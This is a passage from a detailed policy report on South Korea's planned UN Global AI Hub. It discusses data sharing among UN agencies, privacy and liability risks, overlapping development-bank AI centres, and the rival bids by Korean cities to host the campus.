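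Some Koreans want the hub to do much more in this field. Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI company 42Maru and wrote the ETNews column, argues that countries should use the hub to negotiate international rules on AI ethics, safety testing and high-risk systems, and that South Korea should lead that work. That role would go well beyond technical help for developing countries and would bring the hub into the dispute between Washington and the UN over controlling AI. Kim also argues that people will judge the hub by the social problems it solves rather than by how powerful its models are, which is a better guide to what the agencies could do together in the first few years.

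### Sharing data, models and case studies

The second function is cooperation among organizations and countries, including sharing data, models and what DigitalToday calls "demonstration cases". The models are trained AI systems that other teams can adapt, and the demonstration cases are records of what happened when someone tried a tool in practice.

UNHCR's work in Somalia shows why one agency might want another's data. In 2017 it began an experiment called Project Jetson to forecast where people would flee. Displaced Somalis told its staff that families sold their goats before leaving, because the animals could not survive the journey. A fall in local goat prices could therefore be an early sign that people were about to move. WFP monitors market prices in many poor countries because it needs to know who can afford food. A shared store of price data could serve both agencies.

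Sharing models can also save money. A team that needs to recognize damaged buildings after an earthquake could adapt a model already trained to recognize school roofs in satellite images, rather than train one from scratch. The team would still need its own examples and tests.

Case studies should be the easiest of the three to share, because they need not contain personal data. Honest ones will be harder to get, because agencies depend on donors and have more reason to publicize successes than failures, such as a chatbot that nobody used. Yet accounts of failures may be more useful to an agency about to try something similar, so the working groups would do well to require a report on every trial.

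UN bodies can already reuse one another's models and data through the UN computing centre's hub in Geneva. The Korean plan would also bring in governments, companies and researchers. This would make more material available, but each new partner would make it harder to decide who may see it.

### Building and testing tools

The third function is to develop tools and models and to produce real-world examples of their use. This function most needs people in the same place. An agency's field staff explain a problem, engineers build a first version and test it on old records, and the agency then tries it in a few places while its staff check the results. The engineers usually learn something new in each round.

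Resident agency staff would run joint projects and trials on the campus, 김 reported in November 2026. Korea can offer hospitals, ports and employment centres as test sites. But a trial in Korea shows only that a tool works in Korea. Software that reads X-rays well in a Seoul hospital may do badly on images from an old machine in a rural clinic, or with patients who have different diseases. A tool for developing countries will need a second trial where people will use it.

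Testing also raises the question of whose products the hub would favour. Kim Dong-hwan argues that without links to Korean industry the hub could become a diplomatic symbol. He wants Korean companies to carry out its public projects and to have a separate route to supplying international organizations. A declaration President Lee presented in San Francisco in July 2026 also combined the hub's vision of "AI for All" with a promise that South Korea would become "a global hub that expands the global AI market", The Korea Herald reported.

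Kim is right that the agencies will need companies to build and maintain tools. But a special route for Korean firms would be hard to reconcile with UN procurement rules. Agencies normally have to buy through open competition, and their tenders commonly exclude any company that helped write the specification. A Korean firm that designed a tool at the hub might therefore be barred from bidding to supply it.

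### The platform first, then the agencies' own work

Korean negotiators planned the work in two stages, with a joint AI platform first and each agency's own projects second. The Asia Business Daily, which reported the plan, does not define the platform. It would presumably include computing power, software, rules for access, and specialist staff.

Shared engineers are probably the most useful thing such a platform could give IOM. Services such as IOM's WakaWell, which gives young Africans migration advice, need people to add languages, check answers, fix security faults and watch for failures. IOM might need a language specialist for three months and a security engineer for a few days at a time, so hiring either permanently would be wasteful. A pool of engineers could work for IOM in the spring and WHO in the summer, and what they built for one could often help the other.

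The drawback of this order, however, is that the UN may build the wrong platform if it builds one before the agencies have settled on projects. Starting with two or three real projects and then turning their common parts into a platform would take longer to look impressive, but it would show sooner what the agencies need. Policy guidelines hardly need a platform, so that work could begin at once.

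Someone would also have to decide whose project the engineers work on first. An agency with a rich donor could take most of the capacity, and agencies that pay nothing might wait a long time. The negotiators' two stages, as reported, include no way to decide this.

Much of the second stage would happen outside Korea, because the agencies do most of their practical work through offices in other countries. Korea could therefore host an excellent first stage and still have little control over whether a district hospital in another country uses the result.

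### What the nine agencies already have

All nine agencies already have some experience with AI. The table below lists one project from each, along with something a shared hub could plausibly add. The last column contains suggestions, not announced plans.

| Agency | Existing AI project | What a hub could add |
|---|---|---|
| ILO | An index of how exposed each occupation is to generative AI; the 2025 version put one in four workers worldwide in an exposed occupation | Help for labour ministries that want to apply the index to their own job data |
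| IOM | WakaWell, which offers information on safe migration | More languages and regular checks on the answers |
| ITU | Machine-learning contests run through AI for Good | Engineers to turn winning entries into tools that last |
| UNDP | The AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome | Test sites and company partners in Asia |
| UNEP | Satellite alerts about large methane leaks | Training for the officials who receive the alerts |
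| UNHCR | Project Jetson, an experiment in forecasting displacement | Price, weather and food data from other agencies |
| UNICEF | Giga, a joint project with ITU that finds and maps schools, partly from satellite images | Image models shared with agencies that map damage or leaks |
| WFP | HungerMap LIVE, which estimates hunger where recent surveys are missing | Joint forecasts with UNHCR |
| WHO | S.A.R.A.H., a prototype health assistant released in 2024 | Independent testing before a public release |

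These agencies have different mandates but share some technical needs. UNEP and UNICEF need software that analyzes satellite images. UNHCR and WFP forecast crises from patchy data, and IOM and WHO have to give the public reliable answers in many languages. The agencies could form small teams around these shared tasks.

Agencies that already have a working arrangement would gain less. UNDP presents its Rome hub as a model for partnerships between governments and companies, which are also a large part of Korea's offer. For UNDP, the case for Seoul depends on finding partners and test sites that Rome cannot provide.

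### An illustration with methane alerts

UNEP's methane alerts illustrate how one project might use all three functions, though neither UNEP nor the Korean government has proposed this.

Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas sites. Some leaks are large enough for satellites to detect. An AI system scans the images for plumes, and UNEP can notify the government or company responsible. The system's developers reported in 2024 that it had made 457 detections in 22 countries in six months of operation, and that 62 of these had led to formal notifications. In October 2025 UNEP announced that the share of its alerts receiving a response had risen from 1 to 12 per cent in a year.

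The hub could probably help most with policy and standards, since almost nine in ten alerts still went unanswered. It could write a short guideline on who in a ministry should receive an alert, how to inspect the site and how soon to reply. ITU and UNDP could help train the officials.

UNEP could share its images of confirmed plumes so that other teams could train their own models. In return, governments could supply maps of wells and pipelines, which would make it quicker to identify the owner of a leaking site.

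Engineers at the hub could adapt the system to landfills, which also release methane. They could compare its results with ground measurements at a Korean site before trying it in another country.

The order matters because raising the response rate can bring more responses than improving the model. At a response rate of 12 per cent, 100 alerts bring 12 responses. A model that found 20 per cent more leaks would produce 120 alerts and about 14 responses. Doubling the response rate to 24 per cent would bring 24 responses from the original 100 alerts. A hub staffed mainly by engineers might well still choose to improve the model.

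Methane data is also easy to share. Satellite images of gas plumes may embarrass oil companies, but they do not contain medical histories or identify families in hiding.

### Data on refugees and patients

UNHCR and IOM hold records that could endanger people if the wrong government obtained them. In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that UNHCR had collected data on Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, and that Bangladesh had passed it to Myanmar, the country they had fled, to check who might return. Human Rights Watch said many of the refugees had not given informed consent. UNHCR disputed this, saying it had explained the purpose and asked permission.

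A hub would add to this risk by bringing datasets together. Lists of food deliveries and clinic visits may each look harmless without names, but someone who combined them might be able to work out that a particular family was living in a particular camp. The agencies would need to assess the combined data as well as each dataset, and no single agency would naturally be responsible for doing so.

Storing data in Korea might make the agencies less dependent on the United States or China, as Korean officials argue, but the data could still leak. In 2018 hackers stole the personal details of nearly 1,000 North Korean defectors from a South Korean resettlement centre. An agency would want to know who runs the servers, who holds the encryption keys and whether Korean authorities could demand access.

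The agencies also have their own rules on personal data. UN organizations adopted common principles in 2018, but these are broad, and agencies such as IOM and UNHCR have separate, more detailed policies. A patient's record from a WHO project and a migrant's record from an IOM project could therefore be stored on the same campus under different conditions. Applying the strictest rule to every shared project would be the simplest answer and would protect people better, but it could make some research slow or impossible.

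Another answer is federated learning, in which each agency trains a copy of a model on its own computers and sends only the changes to the model to a central team, which combines them. Names and medical records stay at the agency, but attackers can sometimes recover information from the changes. The method also requires agencies to organize their data in compatible ways. Engineers could also build early versions of a tool with artificial records and ask for real ones only when it was ready for testing.

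DigitalToday's account of the joint statement mentions no safeguards for personal data. The full text may contain some, as UNICEF had wanted. Nothing public yet indicates which rules would apply to a shared dataset in Korea.

### Who answers for a faulty tool

Suppose a Korean company working at the hub develops software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. WHO staff help test it, and a health ministry in another country installs it. A nurse there sends a patient home because the software found nothing wrong, but the patient has tuberculosis and infects other people.

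Each party could blame someone else. The company could argue that the ministry ran the software on an old machine it was not designed for. The ministry could reply that it trusted a tool developed with WHO's help. Korea's AI Basic Act imposes duties on companies, but a patient abroad would find it hard to use. WHO would normally be immune from lawsuits.

The UN's treaties on immunity require its organizations to provide a way to settle private claims, but this requirement has not always helped the people harmed. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and American courts upheld its immunity. A faulty X-ray tool would do far less damage, but a patient it harmed could face the same obstacle.

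The clearest safeguards connected with the hub come from October's AI Healthcare Seoul Declaration. The Korea Times' *Lee says AI should be used to bridge health care gaps worldwide* (2026) reports that the declaration came out of the World Bio Summit, which WHO held with the Korean government, and calls for everyone to share the benefits of AI in health. Its central rule is that health AI should be used only for validated purposes and only where humans can supervise it, ZDNet Korea reported. Jeong and Tedros stressed equity and the principle that humans make the final judgement, according to 신 (2026), in *[일문일답] 정은경 장관·WHO 사무총장 "AI 선언문 핵심, 형평성…최종 판단은 인간*.

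In the example, if the company had tested its software only on modern machines in Korean hospitals, the validation rule would bar the ministry from using it on older machines until somebody had tested it on them. But the declaration is a set of principles for cooperation, so a ministry that ignored the rule would not necessarily face a penalty. The declaration also covers only health, though tools that forecast refugee movements or rank job seekers could do harm too.

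Human supervision is a weaker protection than it sounds, because clinics often want this kind of software when they have no specialist to read X-rays, and the nurse may have no good way to tell when it is wrong. A rule that humans make the final decision could then put the blame on the person least able to spot the mistake.

A written agreement for each trial would deal with some of this. It could state who monitors the tool after installation, who can withdraw it, and who compensates people it harms. The working groups could draft these terms before a host country agreement is in place, but compensation would need funding, and the hub does not yet have an operating budget.

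## Other AI hubs in Korea and abroad, and the risk of duplication

By autumn 2026 the Korean government had agreed to set up AI centres with four development banks and had named seven regions for an Asia-Pacific AI programme. UNDP was already running an AI centre in Rome with the Italian government. Most of these bodies offer developing countries some mix of advice, training and trials, as the Global AI Hub is meant to do. In response to worries about duplication, the Korean government says that UN agencies will identify needs and build tools, and the banks will pay to spread them. This division of work is sensible, but the banks' centres plan to do much more than provide funding.

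### The World Bank centre in Songdo

The plan for the oldest of the Korean centres predates the UN bid and Lee's presidency. A Korean vice finance minister and a World Bank managing director announced it in Seoul on 6 December 2024, according to the World Bank's *A Digital Knowledge Center for the World* (2024). The centre opened on 1 December 2025 as the Korea-World Bank Group Global Digital Knowledge Center.

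The centre is a unit of the World Bank with eight staff, inside the bank's existing office in Songdo, according to the finance ministry. The staff study digital problems in developing countries, train officials, provide grants for technical help and look for partners. The ministry calls the centre an "incubator" for the bank's digital and AI projects. A committee from two of the bank's departments chooses the centre's work. According to World Bank (2025), the centre covers three subjects, all involving AI: digital infrastructure, public services and the digital economy.

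The ministry also describes it as the bank's only digital think tank. But the ministry's list of the bank's other knowledge centres includes one in Austria for financial technology and e-government, so there may be some overlap even within the World Bank.

Neither the bank nor the ministry gave a budget at the opening, but Korea finances a World Bank fund for AI and digital projects. The first project approved after the centre opened is for tracking medicines in East Africa. Mozambique already tracks them with a system built on a Korean company's technology. Financial News reported in October that the project will extend the system to neighbouring countries and add AI to detect suspicious transactions and forecast demand.

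The project has no reported results yet, but it is close to what the government wants from the Global AI Hub: somebody builds a tool, one country tries it, and a development bank helps others adopt it. The account of the project mentions no UN agency, although the supply of safe medicines is part of WHO's work.

### Three more banks

The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which lends in Latin America and the Caribbean, came next. Koo Yun-cheol, then finance minister, signed a letter of intent with its president, Ilan Goldfajn, in October 2025. IDB announced an AI hub in Seoul and $20 million in new grants for technology and innovation, part of which would pay for the hub's launch. The two men signed a memorandum in April 2026 and aimed to open the hub by 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *Proposing G20-Level Cooperation for Supply Chain Stability and Economic Recovery* (2026).

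In May, Koo signed a memorandum with the Asian Development Bank (ADB) for a Center for AI Innovation and Development. South Korea is contributing $20 million to the centre, which will be in Seoul and is meant to help train about 3 million people in digital and AI skills by 2035, according to Dhaka Tribune's *ADB to provide $70 billion for Asia-Pacific energy, digital infrastructure development*. 오 (2026) reports in *韓·ADB, AI 신탁기금 공여 협정...한국 들어설 AI센터 운영 지원* that by 11 November the two sides had also signed a trust fund agreement to support the centre's operation.

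In Seoul on 9 September, the African Development Bank signed a letter of intent for a Korea-Africa AI hub. The bank's release, published by allAfrica as *Korea, African Development Bank Sign Deal to Launch Joint Ai Hub* (2026), says that Korean public and private institutions will fund the hub and that it will probably be in Korea. It does not state the amount or name a city. The partners will review progress over two years and may then widen the hub's role.

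The same bank signed two other AI agreements at the same conference. One was with the National Information Society Agency, the public body that is helping to choose the Global AI Hub's site. It would run for three years, according to Whitehead's *AfDB Signs Three-Year AI Letter of Intent With Korea's NIA* (2026). The other, also for three years, was with KAIST, the university where Cha Ji-ho and Kim Woo-chang had taught. It covers policy research, datasets and advice to African governments, according to allAfrica's *KOAFEC 2026* (2026). The same bank director signed both agreements and so knew about the overlap.

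The banks have moved faster than the UN agencies. The ADB centre went from a memorandum to a funding agreement in about six months, while the Global AI Hub still had no operating budget almost nine months after its letter of intent. The number of parties probably explains this more than enthusiasm does. The finance ministry can negotiate with one bank at a time and pay through a trust fund, which both sides are used to. Korea has had such a fund with the African Development Bank since 2006 and had paid $132.8 million into it by May 2026.

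### Seven districts for Korean companies

The Asia-Pacific AI programme, known as AHAP, grew out of the APEC summit in Gyeongju. ETNews described it in July 2026 as separate from the Global AI Hub. The science ministry and NIPA, an industry promotion agency, run it on a 2026 budget of 10.5 billion won (about $7 million). The government plans to support it until 2030.

In July officials were considering zones where companies could test medical AI and robots free of the usual regulations, with priority access to government computing power and visa-free entry for foreign specialists. The programme that opened for applications on 7 September was more modest. *정부, 아태 AI 특화지구 7곳 확정…지역 거점 '글로벌 실증허브'로* (이, 2026) lists seven eligible regions: Jeonnam-Gwangju, Daegu, Busan, North Jeolla, South Gyeongsang, North Chungcheong and Gangwon. They can expect an average of 2.3 billion won each over two years.

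The first year is for trials, and the suggested subjects include on-demand self-driving buses and data sharing between factories. The second year is for turning successful trials into businesses, including help with foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. The programme gives preference to groups that are led by a Korean AI company and include a foreign one.

All this is industrial policy, and it overlaps with the UN project more in name than in purpose. The agencies might find the districts useful for testing tools. The districts are also different from the Asia-Pacific AI Center that APEC members agreed to at Gyeongju. The government's AI Action Plan listed that center separately from a special AI zone, which appears to be the districts.

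### What the Rome hub has delivered

UNDP and Italy's industry ministry launched the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in 2025, after Italy's presidency of the G7. The G7, a group of rich democracies, endorsed the hub. It brings together companies from G7 countries and Africa and has its own money to invest alongside African partners, though UNDP doesn't say how much. Its work is the closest available guide to what a UN agency and a host government can achieve together on AI.

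When a South Korean governor visited in August 2026, companies and partners presented three examples:

- DeepLeaf, a Moroccan start-up, makes AI that assesses the health of crops. It opened its underlying model so that other African founders could build tools for their own crops and countries. UNDP says this now reaches millions of farmers.
- NextAV, a Tunisian company in the hub's computing programme, uses AI to sharpen public satellite images. Terna, the Italian electricity grid operator, is testing whether the images can help it design and monitor infrastructure.
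- Cyber 4.0, an Italian cybersecurity centre, helps African start-ups build security into their systems.

The DeepLeaf figure is impressive for a hub about a year old, but it comes from one of the hub's leaders. UNDP does not say how many farmers the company reached before, or whether their harvests improved. NextAV's work with Terna is still a trial. The hub has clearly helped existing companies find partners and, in NextAV's case, computing power.

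That is still useful, and quicker than building tools from nothing. Keyzom Ngodup Massally, the hub's director, said that "better models do not automatically produce better outcomes" because somebody still has to make the technology work. The Rome hub had an easier job than the Seoul hub will, because one UN agency and one host government were in charge.

The table compares the other bodies as they stood in early December 2026.

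| Body | Founders and form | Money | Place | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank centre | World Bank and Korea; a unit of the bank | No budget given at launch | Songdo | Open since December 2025 |
| IDB AI hub | IDB and Korea; planned as an office of the bank | Part of $20 million in grants | Seoul | Due to open by 2027 |
| ADB AI centre | ADB and Korea; a centre with trust fund support | $20 million from Korea | Seoul | Funding agreement signed |
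| Korea-Africa AI hub | African Development Bank and Korea; legal form not announced | Korean public and private money, amount not announced | Probably Korea | Letter of intent signed |
| Asia-Pacific AI districts | Science ministry and NIPA; a Korean grant programme | 10.5 billion won in 2026 | Seven regions | Applications closed on 23 September |
| Rome hub | UNDP and Italy; a joint initiative | Own investment funds, total not given | Rome | Running since 2025 |

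### Two ministers and one name

In October 2026 the World Bank held its annual AI and digital summit in Seoul, its first outside Washington. About 900 people from some 160 countries attended. Korean ministers promoted the Global AI Hub on two consecutive days but described it differently.

On Monday 19 October, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised that the hub would launch soon and called it a joint platform of the Korean government and international organizations. 박 listed its partners as nine agencies and five development banks, the same as in May.

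The next day Lee Hyoung-il, who had replaced Koo as finance minister, also spoke about a "Global AI Hub". Financial News reported that the hub would bring together in Korea the AI cooperation centres of six development banks. The Korea Herald also reported six banks, and neither account mentions the UN agencies. Lee said the hub's purpose was a global AI basic society and that the World Bank's Songdo centre was playing the leading role.

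The sixth bank is probably the African Development Bank, which signed its letter after the May ceremony. It is less clear why Lee left out the agencies. He was speaking at a World Bank event and may have stressed the part that interested the audience. In April, Koo had told the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, that the Global AI Hub would bring together the AI offices of both the UN and the development banks, so the finance ministry at least started with a single project in mind.

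There may also be a division between ministries. The science ministry signed the UN letter and is choosing the site, while the finance ministry deals with the banks and has secured centres through that work. The two ministries and the foreign ministry briefed diplomats together in July, which suggests they talk to each other. Even so, a delegate who heard both speeches could reasonably have been unsure whether Korea was planning one hub or two.

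President Lee Jae-myung's speech in San Francisco on 24 July did little to clear this up. In *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, Lee (2026) mentioned the Global AI Hub once, as an initiative that Korea was advancing with international organizations. He did not name the UN or the banks, and gave no site, date or budget. Earlier in the speech, he promised a "world-class AI hub" of a different kind, which would link data centres with robots and other physical AI. The emphasis on infrastructure is understandable, since the audience were business leaders.

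### Where the work overlaps

The regional banks do not compete much with one another, since the IDB's hub serves Latin America and the ADB's centre serves Asia and the Pacific. They overlap mainly with the World Bank and the UN agencies, which work worldwide.

Suppose Kenya's agriculture ministry wants software that recognizes crop disease. It could ask the World Bank's centre in Songdo, the Korea-Africa hub, or the Rome hub, which already works with DeepLeaf. KAIST might advise the ministry on policy under an agreement with the African Development Bank. From 2027 the ministry could also approach UNDP or WFP at the Global AI Hub. Four of these five options would involve an institution in Korea, and the ministry might have to explain its problem to each of them.

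Some duplication would do little harm. According to the World Bank, under 1 per cent of people in low-income countries use generative AI tools, so two centres could train officials for years without running out of people to train. A choice of partners also helps a ministry if one is slow or recommends an unsuitable product.

Duplicate tools are more of a problem. If the World Bank's fund spreads one medicine-tracking system across East Africa and an agency at the Global AI Hub develops another, a shipment that crosses a border may be tracked in two databases that cannot exchange records. Advice can also conflict, because the World Bank's centre covers data governance and digital public services, and the Global AI Hub is supposed to write guidelines on governments' use of AI.

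Korea may first run short of engineers and officials who can work with foreign ministries. All these centres want such people, and several want them from the same few institutions. The National Information Society Agency already has an agreement with the African Development Bank and is working on the Global AI Hub's site, and the World Bank expects its centre to work closely with Korea's leading digital agencies. Sharing staff would be easier if the centres were all on one campus. But the World Bank centre is in Songdo and two others are planned for Seoul, so a Global AI Hub in another part of the country would not be near them unless they moved.

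### Who would build and who would pay

The government's division of labour would solve much of this if the institutions followed it. Agencies know more than banks about vaccination or refugee camps, but banks have far more money for nationwide systems. An agency could test a tool in two or three districts, and a bank could then lend a government the money to install it across the country.

No public document appears to set out this arrangement. Press accounts of the May joint statement do not describe it, and the banks' own agreements are evidence against it. According to the African Development Bank's release, the Korea-Africa hub is to support the development, adoption and financing of AI, which covers the agencies' half of the work as well as the banks'. The World Bank's centre does research and gives technical help, and the IDB describes its hub as a way to expand both financing and innovation.

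The timing makes it harder too. The World Bank centre has been open for a year, and the ADB and IDB centres could start before the agencies have tested anything at the Global AI Hub. The centres will need projects in the meantime, and Korean companies have products ready. The government is also preparing a "K-AI package" of aid loans that would combine AI software and data centres with Korean technology and parts, according to a July report, *정부, 개도국에 'AI 통째 수출'…유상 ODA에 K-AI 패키지 얹는다* (오, 2026). The finance minister said at the October summit that Korea would use the package to find projects suited to developing countries' needs.

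Korea has stated a commercial purpose more explicitly for the development banks' hubs than for the UN hub. Koo told the IDB's president that the bank's hub would play a large part in helping Korean companies enter Latin America, according to the finance ministry (기획재정부) release *구윤철 부총리, 미주개발은행(IDB) 총재 면담* (2025). The ministry expected the World Bank centre to spread Korean technical standards around the world.

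If the agencies' tests decide which products the banks finance, and the Korean government pays for both the tests and the banks' centres, an agency may find it awkward to reject a Korean product. This is a reason not to tie the agencies too closely to the banks. A short agreement could deal with the worst of the problem by requiring the institutions to publish a shared list of projects, so that no two of them build the same tool, and by leaving the agencies free to publish bad results.

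The medicine-tracking project would be a good place to try this. WHO could check how well the system has worked in Mozambique before the neighbouring countries rely on it, and the World Bank could agree in advance to withhold money for the expansion until any serious faults were fixed. Neither organisation would have to wait for the Global AI Hub to open.

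## The contest among Korean cities to be the site, May to December 2026

The Ministry of Science and ICT will choose the hub's site through a contest among local governments. Bidders were still waiting for the call for proposals on 30 November 2026, according to *인천, 글로벌 AI 허브 유치전 본격화… 국제기구·산학연 손잡고 총력전* (이, 2026). The call does not appear to have opened by early December. At least five local governments already wanted the hub: Incheon, Goyang and Osan in the capital region around Seoul, and Busan and South Chungcheong Province outside it. A research institute in Gwangju has urged that city to compete as well. It is unclear whether Seoul will bid, or Sejong, where many ministries have their offices.

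### How the government plans to choose

In April, parliament set aside 500 million won (about $330,000) for choosing the site, less than a quarter of what each of the seven Asia-Pacific AI districts can expect over two years. That could pay for studies, site visits and a panel of judges, but not for land or a building. The science ministry runs the process with the National Information Society Agency. 박 reported at the end of June that the government was also creating a new unit for the work.

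Neither the ministry nor the agency appears to have published any criteria, so bidders don't know how much a finished building, an airport or a location outside the capital region will count. They also have to guess how big the campus will be, because the government was still negotiating staff numbers with the UN in May. Twenty people would fit on one floor of an office block, while several hundred would need their own building.

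The timetable has slipped towards the late end of the government's range. In August, local governments expected a call for proposals in the second half of the year and a decision by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *Goyang City to Pursue Hosting of UN Global AI Hub* (2026). By 25 November, Incheon expected the call in December, proposals in January and a choice around February, 김 reported. These dates are still within the range, but they are one bidder's forecast, and the ministry does not appear to have confirmed them.

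A choice in February would leave about ten months to open the hub in 2027. No city could build a campus in that time, so the first staff would have to move into existing offices. Bidders would also have only a few weeks between the call and the deadline, which helps explain why they formed task forces and signed up partners before seeing the rules.

### Incheon and its neighbours in Songdo

Incheon's main argument is that international organizations are already based there. Songdo, the city's planned business district, has 15 of them, including the Green Climate Fund. In July, Mayor Park Chan-dae told their representatives that few cities in the world have so many within walking distance of one another, according to The Asia Business Daily.

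A UN centre arrived first, in 2006. It trains officials from Asia and the Pacific in using information technology for development, which is similar to part of what the hub would do. The World Bank's digital centre is also in Songdo. An agency that moved nearby could ask its neighbours how they recruit, find housing and deal with Korean officials, and might share meeting rooms or training courses with them.

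However, the hub needs to attract different organizations from those in Songdo. None of the three just mentioned is among the nine agencies in the project. UNDP is one of the nine, but it already has its Korean office in Seoul. The organizations in Songdo would make it easier for hub staff to live and work there, but they can't commit WHO or UNICEF to sending anyone.

Incheon has also arranged for the companies that run its airport and port to open airport, harbour and logistics sites for trials of AI tools, according to 이 (2026), in *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본궤도… 산·학·연·관 역할 분담 확정*. A port would suit WFP, which uses AI in logistics. Research institutes, a standards association and the chamber of commerce would then help successful products find investors and reach markets abroad. This help is more relevant to Incheon's companies than to the UN agencies.

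Park made the city's bid a priority after taking office in July and put a vice mayor in charge of a dedicated team. On 30 November, about 100 people, including local members of the National Assembly and representatives of international organizations, attended a ceremony to adopt a joint declaration supporting the bid. A council of companies, universities and public bodies is due to launch on 16 December. Reports of the declaration mention no building or sum of money, although the hub is supposed to open within about a year.

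### Goyang and Osan

Goyang, a commuter city north-west of Seoul, is offering KINTEX, the country's largest exhibition centre. The city argues that the hub could use the centre's offices and conference rooms immediately. It says the journey takes about 40 minutes to Incheon airport, and 18 minutes to Seoul Station on GTX-A, an express rail line.

Goyang's short distance from Seoul may matter more to the agencies than its exhibition halls. The foreign ministry and most embassies are in Seoul, and agency staff would need to meet with both regularly. A campus with resident staff needs office space every day but a large hall only a few times a year, and Goyang's announcement gives no figure for office space.

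Goyang's more distinctive ideas include an "AI for Peace" theme, based on its closeness to the border with North Korea, and courses on AI and international law with the institute that trains judges. It also cites a 2024 BBC article that named it among five sustainable cities, though that is weak evidence that an agency's staff could work there.

Goyang had no firm offer when it launched its bid in July. Its new task force still had to compare locations, revise local ordinances and prepare a budget, according to Asia Business Daily's *Min Kyungsun's AI Initiative*. The mayor, Min Kyung-sun, hopes that one international organization will attract others in a "snowball effect" and turn a commuter town into a city with its own economy. That would benefit Goyang, but it isn't much of a reason to put the hub there.

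Osan, south of Seoul, entered the contest on 15 April, well before the other cities and seven weeks before local elections. It stresses the semiconductor companies nearby and wants to put the hub in Segyo 3, a new town still at the planning stage. That makes the site an awkward choice for an opening in 2027.

Osan also describes the agencies oddly. In Asia Business Daily's *Osan City Pursues 'Global AI Hub' in Segyo 3 New City*, the city links ITU to reducing defects in chip production and WHO to building up the medical hardware industry, but ITU works on telecommunications and WHO on public health. Osan seems to have fitted its descriptions to the industries it already has.

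### Busan's offices now and tower later

Busan, the country's second-largest city, has published the clearest plan for where the hub's staff would work. It intends to secure offices in the Centum City business district that staff could move into in 2027. It would provide a dedicated base in the district's Unicorn Tower by 2030, as 권 (2026) reported in *"글로벌 AI 허브 유치하겠다" 부산시 AI 대전환 전략 발표* on 28 October.

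This plan fits the national timetable better than a promise to build a campus. The hub could also start small, and nobody would have to pay for permanent space until it was clear how many agencies were sending people. Staff would have to move offices after about three years, but within the same district.

Busan Mayor Chun Jae-soo signed cooperation agreements for the bid with partners chosen to fill particular gaps. Intel Korea and Megazone Cloud, a cloud computing company, could help with technology, and Pusan National University with research. Royal Russell School, a British school, was included because foreign staff will want to know about schooling for their children. Another partner is the office that manages the UN cemetery for soldiers who died in the Korean War. The cemetery gives Busan a historical tie to the UN but has little practical use for software development.

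The city counts more than 7,600 digital companies with about 41,000 workers, an average of between five and six each, so most must be very small. They could adapt tools or run local trials, but few would have the staff to maintain a system in several countries for years.

Busan's weakness is its distance from Incheon airport. The city is in the far south-east, so many visitors from Africa, Europe or Latin America would land at Incheon and then take a train or another flight.

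### South Chungcheong is bidding too

South Chungcheong's governor, Park Soo-hyun, visited UNDP's Rome hub in August, but UNDP's account of the visit did not say that the province wanted to host the Korean one. That became clear on the governor's next trip, to New York in October, when the province made contacts aimed at attracting the Global AI Hub, as 오 (2026) reported in *충남도, 미국서 5382억원 투자유치 협약…2071만 달러 수출계약*. The same trip brought investment agreements worth 538.2 billion won.

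The Rome visit now looks like preparation for the bid. The province requested it, so it isn't evidence that UNDP favours South Chungcheong. UNDP wrote that people call the province "the AI capital of Korea", but the province uses that slogan for itself.

South Chungcheong can point to large projects, most of which are still plans:

- In September it signed an agreement with companies for a data centre in the port city of Dangjin, with an investment of 1.24 trillion won, according to 양 (2026), in *충남도, 당진에 AI 데이터센터 건립…1조2405억 투입 산업 생태계 확대*.
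- Cheonan and Asan, two neighbouring cities, are to become a national pilot for using AI in transport, safety, energy and administration. 정 (2026), in *충남 첫 K-AI 도시, 천안·아산에서 시작*, put the cost at 610.9 billion won.
- The province has set up what it calls the country's first AI Basic Society Division, Kim (2026) reported in *South Chungcheong Province Launches People-Centered 'Chungnam-style AI Basic Society'*.

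The division costs far less than the other two but may be the most relevant. It gives the province officials who work on the idea the government is promoting abroad, and the agencies could see what happens when a local government tries it. The data centre would matter only if the hub had a right to use it, and nothing suggests that the hub would have that right.

The province also borders the capital region, and high-speed trains connect Cheonan and Asan with Seoul. South Chungcheong could be a compromise if the government wants to avoid the capital region without asking foreign staff to live far from it.

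### Gwangju has the computers

The Gwangju Institute, a local policy research body, made the case for Gwangju. Gwangju has since merged with South Jeolla Province to form a special city, and it is unclear whether the new city will bid.

Gwangju's strongest asset is the national AI data centre and its GPUs. But a UN team can use a data centre from anywhere with a good connection, so the GPUs are a better argument for South Korea than for Gwangju. The surrounding district also has offices, and in November its managers were looking for start-ups and investors to fill 21 units in a new building near the data centre, according to 유 (2026), in *인공지능산업융합사업단(AICA), 광주 첨단3지구 'AI 창업동' 입주 기업 모집*.

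The institute also thinks Gwangju would suit discussions about democratic control of AI, because the city had a pro-democracy uprising in May 1980. It argues that the merged city could serve as a test site, since its farms, islands, fishing ports and industrial complexes are under one local government. An agency could try a tool for ageing villages there and deal with a single set of officials.

From 2019 to 2024, Gwangju signed agreements with 349 companies, and companies opened or moved more than 160 offices there, creating 2,173 jobs. The institute argues that the city needs the hub because this growth is unlikely to continue now that the government has designated rival AI centres in other regions. Gwangju is also the only contender with a published list of its own shortcomings. According to The Asia Business Daily, the institute says the city needs international schools, health care and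 housing for foreigners, better telecommunications, and normal service at Muan airport, which closed after a crash killed 179 people in December 2024.

### The offers side by side

The table relies mostly on what the contenders and their supporters have published to promote themselves.

| Place | In the capital region? | Offices or site | Access | International links | AI facilities and test sites |
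|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incheon | Yes | Songdo; no building announced | International airport in the city | 15 organizations in Songdo | Airport, port, smart city, biotech companies |
| Goyang | Yes | Offices and conference rooms at KINTEX | 40 minutes to Incheon airport, 18 to Seoul Station | Large conference venue | Technology and media districts due by 2027 |
| Osan | Yes | Segyo 3, a planned new town | No travel times published | None cited | Semiconductor companies |
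| Busan | No | Centum City offices in 2027, dedicated base by 2030 | Far from Incheon airport | UN cemetery office is a partner | Port, smart city, data centres |
| South Chungcheong | No | Unclear | High-speed rail to Seoul from Cheonan and Asan | Contacts in Rome and New York | Planned data centre and pilot city |
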